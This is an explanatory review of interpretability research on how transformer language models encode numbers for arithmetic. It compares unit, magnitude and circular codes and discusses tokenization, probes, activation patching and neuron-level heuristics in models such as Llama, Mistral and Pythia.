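# How transformers represent numbers for arithmetic: separate units, continuous magnitudes and circular codes

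## Three ways a network can store a number

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, do arithmetic on vectors. A model converts the text "36" into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and every later step works on such lists. Researchers studying number representation try to identify which features of a list make it stand for 36 rather than 37.

Published accounts of how networks store numbers fall into three groups. In a unit code, a particular unit turns on for a number such as 36, or for a narrow set of numbers around it. In a magnitude code, the vector extends further along one direction for larger numbers. In a circular code, the network represents 36 as angles on one or more circles, much as the hands of a clock show the time. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models whose internals researchers can inspect, and these are smaller or older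 than the leading systems of 2026.

### From text to vectors

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a piece of text with its own entry in a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a group of digits. For each token, the model looks up a stored vector called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

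Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. When the model reaches the equals sign in "36 + 21 =", for example, attention can bring over information from the residual streams at "36" and "21". The feed-forward part (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. From the residual vector x it computes thousands of hidden values with the formula a = f(w · x + b), where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and f is a function that maps negative inputs to zero or close to it. (Many recent models multiply two such sums together, which makes little difference here.) The unit that computes each value is called a neuron, and a is its activation. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in the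 vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A neuron is a single unit of the network with its own weights. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property, and its strength is how far an activation vector extends along that direction. Each neuron defines a direction, but most directions involve several neurons, so a network can have a feature for "this number is 36" even if each neuron involved also responds to dozens of other things. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary.

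### How tokenizers split 4,736

The size of the number a single vector has to hold depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model runs.

| Scheme | Examples | 4736 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Byte pair encoding, no rule for numbers | GPT-3, GPT-J | depends on the number: 47·36, 473·6, 4·736 or other splits |
| One token per digit | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen 2 | 4·7·3·6 |
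| Groups of three from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 | 473·6 |
| Groups of three from the right | the same models, if the user types 4,736 | 4·736, with a comma token between |

Byte pair encoding builds its vocabulary by merging the character sequences that occur most often in a body of text. It treats digits the same way as letters, so it splits numbers haphazardly. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) note that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not, and they show that GPT-3's tokenizer breaks numbers of the same length in different places. Later developers split numbers by a fixed rule. Some made each digit a token, and according to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Qwen3 still mostly works that way, while Olmo 3 mainly uses groups of three. Others gave every string of one to three digits its own token,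 and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) includes OpenAI's open-weight models in this group. Longer numbers then break from the left, so 2164 becomes 216·4 (*Integer tokenization is now much less insane*, 2024).

Outsiders have to infer how closed models split numbers into tokens. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* repeated a rumour that Claude groups digits from the right. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used Anthropic's token-counting tool on increasingly long strings of digits for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The token count rises at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on, which fits groups of three. Desyatirikov takes the groups to start from the left, but groups from the right would produce the same counts, so it is unclear whether these models receive 4736 as 473·6 or as 4·736.

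The direction in which digits are grouped into tokens matters for addition. Grouped in threes from the left, 4736 + 8791 = 13527 becomes 473·6 + 879·1 = 135·27, and the answer's tokens do not line up with the input tokens that determine them. Grouped from the right, it becomes 4·736 + 8·791 = 13·527, where 527 depends only on 736 and 791, and 13 depends on 4, 8 and a carry. Singh and Strouse forced grouping from the right by adding commas to sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Both models were March 2023 versions, now long out of date, and the gap was already narrower in the stronger one.

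With coarser tokens, a model also has to compute more in each forward pass, the single run of the network that produces one token. A model with three-digit tokens has to work out all of 347 + 231 = 578 at once, whereas a model with single-digit tokens can write the 5 and leave the 7 and the 8 for later. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, with the digits in reverse order so that carries run in the direction of writing. Some models used one kind of token for the inputs and the other kind for the answer. The format of the answer largely determined how reliably training succeeded. The vector at the equals sign contained all three digits of the answer if the model had to write them as one token, and otherwise little more than the next digit. The effect on final accuracy was less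 clear-cut. Among the best runs, models with digits in and whole numbers out reached 98.9%, against 98.6% for the reverse arrangement.

So three-digit tokens force a network to hold any of a thousand values in one vector, and there the choice of code becomes pressing.

### The number 36 in three codes

Suppose a network must store a whole number from 0 to 99 in a vector no longer than 1. We limit the length because transformers rescale the residual vector before each layer reads it, so a network cannot gain precision by making all the values larger. Suppose also that whatever reads the vector picks the number whose vector is nearest. The noise margin for 36, meaning the size a disturbance must exceed to cause an error, is then half the distance between its vector and the nearest vector for another number.

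The unit code gives each number its own axis. 36 is a vector with a 1 in the place for 36 and zeros in the other 99 places. Any two numbers lie √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so 36 resembles 37 no more than it resembles 90, and the margin is large, at 0.71. But the code needs 100 dimensions, and nothing in it shows that 37 comes after 36. In a softer version, each unit responds to a range of numbers, say strongly to 36 and weakly to 34, 35, 37 and 38. This version can use fewer units and makes neighbouring numbers somewhat similar, but its margin is smaller.

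The magnitude code uses one dimension. If 0 is at −1 and 99 is at +1, then n is at 2n/99 − 1, which places 36 at −0.273 and 37 at −0.253. Position therefore shows the numbers' order and rough size. But neighbours are only 0.02 apart, so a disturbance of about 0.01 can turn 36 into 35 or 37. Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, describe an example in a small vision network (not a transformer). They trained it on pairs of images to tell whether someone had added an object, removed one or only moved the objects around, with never more than three in view. Its internal vectors for new images still lined up by number of objects, up to the thirty they tested. Scenes with zero to six objects formed separate clusters along the line. Beyond six the clusters overlapped, so position gave a fair estimate of the count but not the exact number.

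The circular code works with remainders. A circle with period T places n at the angle 360° × n/T, which is the point (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T), and numbers that differ by a multiple of T land on the same spot. With T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, the number 36 becomes four angles:

| Period | Remainder of 36 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (even) | 0° |
| 5 | 1 | 72° |
| 10 | 6 (the last digit) | 216° |
| 100 | 36 | 129.6° |

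A circle with period 2 has only two positions, opposite each other, so it needs one dimension. The other three circles need two dimensions each, for a total of seven.

Reading the number back starts with the small circles. An even number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 must end in 6, and the circle with T = 10 confirms this. The candidates are then 6, 16, 26 and so on up to 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with T = 100, so the reading from that circle can be off by nearly 18° and still identify the right candidate. Without the small circles, it would have to be accurate to within 1.8°.

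In this code, the nearest numbers to 36 are 26 and 46, which match it on every circle except the one with the longest period. If all four circles have the same radius, 26 and 46 are each 0.31 away from 36, while 37 is 1.20 away, further than 86. The code also wraps around, so 99 is a neighbour of 0 and 100 would coincide with 0. Adding a straight magnitude direction alongside the circles turns the code into a helix and removes that ambiguity.

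Larger ranges bring out the difference in cost. For 0 to 999 the circular code here gains one more circle, with T = 1000.

| Code | Dimensions, 0–99 | Margin, 0–99 | Dimensions, 0–999 | Margin, 0–999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 100 | 0.71 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Magnitude | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Circular | 7 | 0.15 | 9 | 0.14 |

On these figures, the circular code looks efficient. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also reject both extremes, N separate dimensions as wasteful and a single dimension as too limited. But these figures come from an idealised comparison. A real network has thousands of dimensions, may not need exact values, and has to compute with the number as well as store it.

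The three codes also produce different errors. If the correct number is 36, slightly disturbing a magnitude code gives a near miss, 35 or 37. In the circular code, the most likely errors are 26 and 46, which keep the last digit. In a unit code, all wrong answers are equally likely. A model's errors can therefore suggest which code it uses before anyone examines its internals, although combining several codes would make the pattern less clear.

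### Discrete or continuous, in neurons or in directions

People arguing about number codes often conflate two questions. The first is whether the code arranges numbers discretely or continuously. The second is whether the code is in single neurons or in directions that involve many neurons.

Whole numbers are discrete under any code, so finding a hundred separate vectors for a hundred numbers doesn't show whether the code itself is discrete or continuous. In a continuous code, the vectors lie along a line or a curve with close numbers near each other, and the points between them also represent values (halfway between 36 and 37 is 36.5). In a strictly discrete code, the points between them have no meaning. Circular codes show that a code can be more or less continuous. With a period of T = 100, the whole numbers sit close enough together on the circle to nearly form a smooth curve, while with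 T = 2 they occupy only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

Rotating the whole space can spread any of the three codes across neurons. Rotation preserves every distance, along with the margins and the look-alikes, but each neuron then carries a mixture. If the magnitude direction is (0.6, 0.8) across two neurons, both neurons' activations rise with the number, and neither is the magnitude neuron. Rotating a unit code can leave no neuron that responds to 36 alone, though one direction still does. A neuron that fires only for 36 is therefore evidence that the code is both discrete and local, while failure to find one is evidence only against a local code. Much current work leans towards directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes many of the standard experiments as based on the assumption that subspaces, not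 individual neurons, are the basic units of representation, with the single neuron as a special case.

Neuroscientists have a version of this dispute about single neurons. Some neurons are tuned to a preferred number. Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026), in *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, recorded 247 neurons in two macaques that had to make between one and five hand movements. While the animals planned, 85 of the neurons responded to the number alone, each firing most for one value and less for values further from it. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* describes the same profile in recordings from human patients. Other neurons fire steadily more, or steadily less, as the number grows. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, tested 57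 neurons with 2 to 32 dots and found 14 that rose and 17 that fell. The tuned cells resemble a unit code with broad units, and the steadily changing ones resemble a magnitude code. Neither kind repeats at regular intervals, as a circular code would require. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, note that steadily changing cells are better suited to judging which of two numbers is larger, and tuned cells to judging whether two numbers are the same. When they simulated only rising and falling cells and added noise, the usual analysis classed a good many of them as tuned to 2, 3 or 4. At the ends of the range, the two kinds are hard to tell apart even without noise. Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues (2025), in *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses*, point out that a cell that prefers the largest number tested looks much like one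 that keeps rising. In Seidler and colleagues' data, 52 of the 85 cells preferred 1 or 5, although the preferences held up when they split the trials in half.

### Probes and activation patching

Researchers can read and change every activation in an artificial network. To interpret the activations, they can train a probe, which is a small model, often just a weighted sum. The probe predicts a property of the number from the activations, such as its last digit, its size or whether it is even. If the predictions are accurate on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract.

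A failed probe does not show that the information is missing. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, and therefore tried nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information it finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a direct test of this in language models, on behaviours other than arithmetic. The experimenters broke activations into features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's output. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list.

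*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes removal of this kind, which tests whether the model relies on a piece of information, from activation patching, which tests whether the information is enough to produce a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the technique as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris, then "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. In the third run, it processes the Colosseum sentence again, but with the activation at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards Paris, that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

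Probing and patching can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects affected the model's count, although probes could read the count only weakly from those tokens. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the same tokens, but patching them didn't affect the model's count. Patching is stronger evidence of what a network computes with, because the experimenter changes the suspected cause and sees whether the answer changes.

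Patching a whole vector shows only that the number is somewhere in it. To identify the code, the experimenter has to replace part of the vector, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how to do this for a single direction. For example, the answers to "36 + 21 =" and "58 + 21 =" are 57 and 79. Moving the entire vector for 58 into the first problem should give 79 under any code. Suppose the experimenter instead moves only the coordinates on the small circles, T = 2, 5 and 10, and leaves the large circle alone. If the network uses a circular code, it should now represent 38, the number close to 36 that ends in 8, and answer 59. There would be no reason to expect 59 if the network used a magnitude direction or a set of reserved units.

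## The case for a magnitude along one direction

The simplest way to represent a quantity is as a position on a line. Each neuron in a transformer starts from a weighted sum of the residual vector, so if larger numbers lie further along some direction u, one weighted sum recovers the number. Comparing two numbers takes one subtraction, since if the vectors x_a and x_b hold the numbers a and b, u · (x_a − x_b) is positive whenever a is larger. A rough position on the line is also enough to judge whether a price is high or a town is small. A strict unit code doesn't represent the order of the numbers, and a circular code loses that order when it wraps around.

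If models store a quantity as a magnitude along one direction, researchers should be able to find that direction, and moving a vector along it should raise or lower the number in the model's answer.

### Finding the direction and pushing along it

Some of the clearest evidence concerns numbers that do not appear in the prompt. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked models for six properties of people and places, including birth year, population and latitude, with 1,000 well-known entities for each. They took the vector at the end of each name and applied partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that finds the few directions along which the vectors vary most closely with the model's answers. Llama 2 13B's vectors have 5,120 dimensions, but seven directions predicted the birth years it gave with an R² of 0.91, where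 R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for and 1 is perfect. R² was at least 0.79 for the other properties, except for elevation, at 0.43.

Heinzerling and Inui call a code monotonic if the order of the values matches the order along a direction u. For values q_h > q_i > q_j, the vectors satisfy x_h − x_j = α_hj · u and x_i − x_j = α_ij · u, with α_hj > α_ij. This fixes the order but not the spacing. To test for such a code, they added growing multiples of one PLS direction to the vectors around a name, in five neighbouring layers. Llama 2 13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. As the multiple grew, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Multiples in the opposite direction lowered it to 1882 and then no further than 1880. Across 100 entities not used to fit the regression, the rank correlation between the multiple added and the birth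 year in the answer was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together.

The steps were very uneven. The model gave the population of the German town of Zittau as 40,000. The smallest push raised this to 10 million, and larger ones raised it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, which are population figures for China and the world. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that numerals common in the training data account for some of these jumps.

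The directions were not specific to one property, either. Pushing along the birth-year direction also moved the answers about years of death, with a correlation of 0.68. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property under test and 0.53 for the others. Some of this is expected, because people born later also tend to die later. But Heinzerling and Inui also raise the possibility that the smaller model has a shared direction for small and large, which context then turns into years or metres. A shared direction would support the magnitude view.

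### Judging which is larger

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, applied the same method to comparisons, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. With the best of ten prompts, Llama 3 8B answered about 75% of the questions about birth and death years correctly, but only 56% of those about the latitudes of places. Five PLS directions predicted each property with an R² above 0.8. The researchers then pushed the vector for the second name along the first of these directions. In the earlier layers, this changed the answer clearly more often than a push in a random direction, although the difference was small for latitude. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results for birth years. The measure counts every changed answer, whether or not the change is the one a later birth year would require. The results therefore show that the direction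 influences the comparison, but not that the model uses it to determine the order of the two years.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any number above 32 is a sensible ending, and the model gave such endings 82 percentage points more probability than the rest. To find the parts responsible, they replaced the inputs to individual components with those from a sentence whose first year ended in 01. A few attention heads carry the 32 to the end of the sentence, and the last four feed-forward layers then raise the scores of later years. In the layer they studied most closely, no single neuron performed the comparison, but the combined output of the ten most important neurons roughly did.

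The vectors entering these layers lay along an arc in order of year, much as the magnitude view predicts. Yet deleting the dimensions that held this order changed performance little. When Hanna and colleagues removed all the information about the year that a weighted sum could extract from the attention heads' output, the lead of 82 points fell only to 65. The feed-forward layers may have worked partly as a lookup table that maps a year to the years after it. The mechanism also switched on when earlier years were correct. For a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still favoured later years.

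### Calculating with values

A stronger version of the view holds that models also do arithmetic on magnitudes. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 701,000 parameters to add and multiply seven-digit binary numbers, using three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs. It was almost perfect on the remaining quarter after about 50 passes through the training data for addition and 250 for multiplication. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because when the model was trained on random answers, which it could only memorise, it reached only 87.8% accuracy on the training examples after 1,000 passes.

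Maltoni and Ferrara considered two other ways a model might do arithmetic. It might manipulate symbols, adding column by column and carrying. Or it might work in three stages, which they call encoding, regression and decoding. It would first turn the digits of the two numbers into vectors that represent their values, then compute the value of the result as a smooth function of those vectors, in what they call value space, and finally turn that value back into digits. Value space is attractive because it removes the jumps that written numbers have. In binary, 1 + 126 gives 01111111 and 1 + 127 gives 10000000, so all eight digits change although the value rises by only one.

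They favoured the second account, partly because small transformers can also learn sines and square roots, which would be complicated to compute digit by digit. They also withheld regions of the input space during training and removed value information from the internal vectors, and concluded that the results supported this account. But the proposal requires only that vectors represent values, not that they do so along a single direction. Decoding would also be hard, because writing the last digit of a sum requires the value to within one unit.

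*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) tested whether general-purpose models encode a number's magnitude along one direction. Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B were given 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits. Linear probes predicted each number from the vector at its last digit, and the model's answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and probes with a hidden layer did no better than linear ones. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the estimates mostly reflected the number of digits, but by layer 10 they were close to the true values.

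To test whether these values influence the answer, Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral 7B's vectors along the direction that predicted its result. Shifting them in layers 14 to 19 increased the answer in 73% of cases. For 2936 + 3519, for instance, the answer rose from 6455 to 12515. Any larger number counted as a success, so the test shows that the shift can make the answer larger or smaller but not that it can set a specific value.

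Zhu and colleagues' patching results on the input numbers fit the magnitude view less well. In 5678 + 1234, a probe can read the whole first number from the vector at its last digit, the 8. They replaced that vector with the one at the last digit of 9999. If Mistral 7B took the number from the magnitude at that position, it would have answered 11233, which is 9999 + 1234. Instead it answered 6913, which is 5679 + 1234. Replacing the vector at the 5 gave 10912, which is 9678 + 1234. Each position contributed only its own digit, so the model did not use the whole number that the probe had found at the 8. The test relies on Mistral's single-digit tokens, so it can't be repeated inside a three-digit token.

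### Smaller gaps between larger numbers

The probes of Zhu and colleagues predicted log₂(n), the logarithm of the number, because the raw values covered too wide a range. "Linearly" in their title therefore describes a line on which doubling a number always moves it by the same distance:

p(n) = c + k · log n

On a logarithmic number line, the position of n is p(n) = c + k · log(n), where c and k are constants. The gap between n and n + 1 is k · log(1 + 1/n), or roughly k/n, so it shrinks as numbers grow. Equal ratios are equal distances, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. This spacing would account for Weber's law, a nineteenth-century finding in psychology that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity.

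The spacing also determines which numbers are easiest to confuse. If the numbers up to 1,000 are evenly spaced on a line of length 2, a disturbance of 0.001 is enough to confuse any number with its neighbor. With logarithmic spacing, it takes a disturbance of 0.10 to confuse 1 with 2, but only 0.00014 to confuse 999 with 1,000.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing of numbers in six models. They took groups of numbers close to successive powers of ten and used principal component analysis (PCA) to project their vectors onto the direction of greatest variation. Then they estimated β, the ratio of each gap between groups to the gap before it. Even spacing would give β = 10, since the distance from 100 to 1,000 is ten times that from 10 to 100. Logarithmic spacing would give β = 1, and values below 1 mean even stronger compression.

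| Model | β along the PCA direction | β along the PLS direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Most of the PCA figures are close to logarithmic or below it, although in Llama 3.1 8B the projection barely kept the numbers in order. PLS, which fits a direction to the raw values, showed less compression in every model. The spacing thus depends on the direction chosen, and AlQuabeh and colleagues did not test which direction, if any, the models use. As a control, they repeated the measurement with random letter strings as long as the numbers. In Pythia these strings also fell largely in order of length, with β = 0.53, almost the same as for numbers. Length in tokens could therefore produce part of the pattern, although the letter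 strings lay less neatly along a line.

In March 2026, Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances instead of projections. The study took 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, placed them in short sentences and measured how far apart their vectors were. It then tested whether the distance d between two numbers follows

d = a + b · |log n₁ − log n₂|

or the same formula without the logarithms. In Llama 3 8B, at the layers with the best fit, the logarithmic version had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, against 0.14 to 0.32 for the plain one. The logarithmic version also won in every layer of the upper half of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same preference. Cacioli links this to the training data. In a large sample of web text, the frequency of a whole number n fell roughly as n^−0.77, and theories of efficient coding predict that a system with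 limited capacity will give more room to the values it meets most often. Nobody has yet trained a model on text with a different distribution of numbers to see whether the spacing changes.

The probes used by Zhu and colleagues already assumed a logarithmic scale, so there was little conflict on this point for Cacioli to settle, though Cacioli presents the result as settling one. Cacioli's choice of numbers also limits what the study could find. Sixteen of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in zero, so a circle that tracked the last digit would put those 16 in the same place, and the distances between them would not reveal it.

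The causal tests had mixed results. Cacioli fitted a direction that predicted the logarithm of a number and pushed along it while the models compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, the push changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the distances fitted the logarithmic pattern best, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push. In Mistral 7B, the ratios were 2.9 at an early layer and 2.3 at the layer of best fit. The effect may be weak in Llama's later layers because the comparison doesn't use the logarithmic arrangement there, or because the fitted direction was wrong. With 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers, many different directions fit perfectly.

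### Good estimates, few exact numbers

Despite these high correlations, the probes seldom recover the exact number. At every layer of every model that Zhu and colleagues tested, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true value. For a ten-digit number, even a prediction within 1% can be off by tens of millions.

A high correlation is easy to reach when the numbers cover such a wide range. For example, a probe that detected only how many digits a number has might guess about 47,500 for every five-digit number. If the numbers were split equally among lengths from two to ten digits, this probe would still have an R² of 0.99 on the logarithmic scale.

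Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, obtained more precise estimates. They used numbers in both ordinary and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10², and recovered the logarithm of both from a single direction in Mistral 7B with an R² above 0.998. The median error was 2.3%, or about 13 for a number like 580, but it rose to 19% on text from scientific papers. A probe trained on one notation did much worse on the other, so the model itself may not use the direction they found for both to represent size.

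Yuchi and colleagues found that the line was too coarse for some comparisons, which limits the defence that comparison and estimation rarely need the exact number. When they estimated both numbers from the line and compared the estimates, accuracy fell as soon as the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and it was no better than chance for numbers within about 15% of each other. Yet the models made no errors when they compared two numbers in the same notation. In four of the seven open models, a different probe, trained on the vector at the end of the question to predict which number was larger, was also much more reliable on close pairs. Those four models appear to use more precise information than the two estimates to make the comparison.

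With mixed notation, the same seven models answered only 50% to 70% of comparisons correctly, although that second probe reached 93% to 99%. Fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average to 91.6%, and also training them to improve the probe's prediction raised it to 94.8%. This suggests that a better internal comparison leads to better answers, but Yuchi and colleagues did not alter the representation while a model was answering.

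The model may still encode the exact value in another form. Changing the last digit of a ten-digit number alters its logarithm by less than a ten-millionth, so recovering that digit would barely improve the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the logarithm.

### A line, or a curve with a line inside it

*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a number's representation the line accounts for. It tested commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which turn a piece of text into a single vector. For decimals between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of the vector's entries recovered the value with an R² of at least 0.96, but the direction of greatest variation held only 3% to 29% of the total variation. Once the data included negative numbers, that direction mainly separated negative from positive, and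 size moved to other directions. Davies and colleagues conclude that these models do not represent numbers as truly continuous values. Their measurements support the narrower claim that value is a small part of what the vectors contain, because a continuous curve through many dimensions would also leave little variation along any one direction.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared possible shapes for number representations in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. The researchers took the vectors at the equals sign as the models added and multiplied numbers from 0 to 99. For each of many quantities, such as the first number, the sum or a carry, they tested which of several shapes best explained the vectors, penalizing unnecessary flexibility. A plain line fit best in none of the 1,457 comparisons. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes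 with the value, fit best in 1,208, and a torus, which combines two circles, in 230. Many of the quantities were single digits, for which a long line would not be expected, but the ribbon also usually fit best for the two input numbers and their sum. Since a ribbon includes a straight component, these results are compatible with a magnitude but count against the idea that it is the whole code.

Kumar and colleagues also checked how much a successful probe establishes. Before they adjusted the vectors, 89% of the combinations of model, task, layer and quantity passed the test for readable information. They then removed related quantities from the vectors, because a probe for the last digit of a product may instead be reading the product of the two last digits. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not grow after the removal, so they classed the shape as inherited from those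 other quantities. Erasing the directions that the shape occupied lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for erasing all the directions the probe used. Only 46 cases met all four of their criteria: readable information, a well-supported shape, a shape not inherited from other quantities, and an effect on the output. They consider that count conservative because each case had to clear every threshold.

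A model can use a straight direction even when the numbers themselves lie on a curve, just as you can tell which of two people on a spiral staircase is further up from their heights alone. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that numbers in a Qwen model lie on a curved surface, but interventions show that the model compares them through linear directions. This is the best evidence so far for a magnitude code, though it concerns comparison, the task for which a line should be enough. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) proposes that projection onto a line may serve operations that depend on order, while the remaining dimensions may serve those that have to tell one number from another.

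## The case for separate units that respond to particular numbers

If a model represents numbers as points on a straight line, 158 lies right beside 157 and 159, which makes it difficult to produce exactly 158. Neurons that detect particular groups of numbers help. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 rules out most other answers, and one that activates for results ending in 8 separates 158 from 157 and 159.

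In its strongest form, the view is that a model does arithmetic with thousands of such detectors. Each one switches on for certain operands (the numbers in the problem) or certain results, and raises the scores of certain answers. The model writes the number with the highest total score, so it doesn't need to represent the answer's value as a single quantity or follow a procedure such as carrying.

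Feed-forward layers suit this scheme because their neurons' outputs add up. If a_n is the activation of neuron n, v_n is its output vector and u_r is the vector the model uses to score the answer r, then the neurons together contribute roughly

score(r) = Σ a_n (v_n · u_r)

where the sum runs over all the neurons. For 226 − 68, suppose one active neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another adds a point to every answer ending in 8, and a third adds a point to every answer from 140 to 160. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two.

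Detecting sets of numbers also takes fewer units than having one unit per number. A strict unit code for 0 to 999 needs 1,000 units, but 30 are enough if ten detect the hundreds digit, ten the tens digit and ten the last digit. For vectors of length 1, this smaller code has a noise margin of 0.41, which is less than the strict unit code's 0.71 but about three times the margin of the circular code with nine dimensions. Its drawback is that 158 is as similar to 958 as to 157.

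### A bag of heuristics

The main evidence for this view comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, and describe Llama 3 8B in most detail. They used problems of the form "226 − 68 =" for each of the four basic operations, with only numbers that the model reads and writes as single tokens, and kept only the problems that the model solved correctly.

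They located the computation by patching activations from a different problem into one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from one number, or from the operator, to the equals sign. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer at that position. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards.

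Patching one neuron at a time showed that very few had a large effect. For each operation, the 200 most influential neurons in each of these later layers, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough to produce correct answers when the other neurons were held at their average activations. About 45% of the neurons important for any one operation were important only for that operation.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands and checked which number tokens its output vector promotes. One neuron in layer 24 is active in subtraction when the result is between 150 and 180, and promotes the tokens in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder (for instance, when the first operand is even), a pattern in the digits or two equal operands. In division, some promote a small set of possible answers. Neurons that depend on both operands tend to promote the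 results directly. A neuron that depends on one operand usually can't, since knowing that the first operand is even, for example, doesn't determine the answer. Later neurons often seem to use its output as an input.

An automatic test compared the problems that activated a neuron most with the problems that fit a given rule. If the two lists overlapped by more than 60%, the neuron counted as a match for that rule. Of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

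In one experiment to test these labels, the researchers set every neuron of a single type to zero and gave the model 100 problems that fit that type's rule and 100 that did not. Removing the neurons for an even first operand, for example, should reduce accuracy more on problems like 226 − 68 than on problems like 227 − 68. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and by less on the others. Many answers were still correct, partly because the rules overlap. When one type is removed, the other neurons still make 158, the answer to 226 − 68, more likely.

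They therefore also removed neurons of several types at once. For each problem, they used the operands and the result to determine which rules applied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. In models of different sizes, this lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer left accuracy near zero. This is the stronger of the two results, because the labels were enough to identify the neurons that a given problem depended on.

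Nikankin and colleagues used published versions of Pythia from different points in its training to check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, and found no sign of one. At each stage from step 23,000 to step 143,000, removing the matching heuristic neurons destroyed accuracy. On average, heuristic neurons that also appear in the final model accounted for 79% of what the heuristics contributed at each stage.

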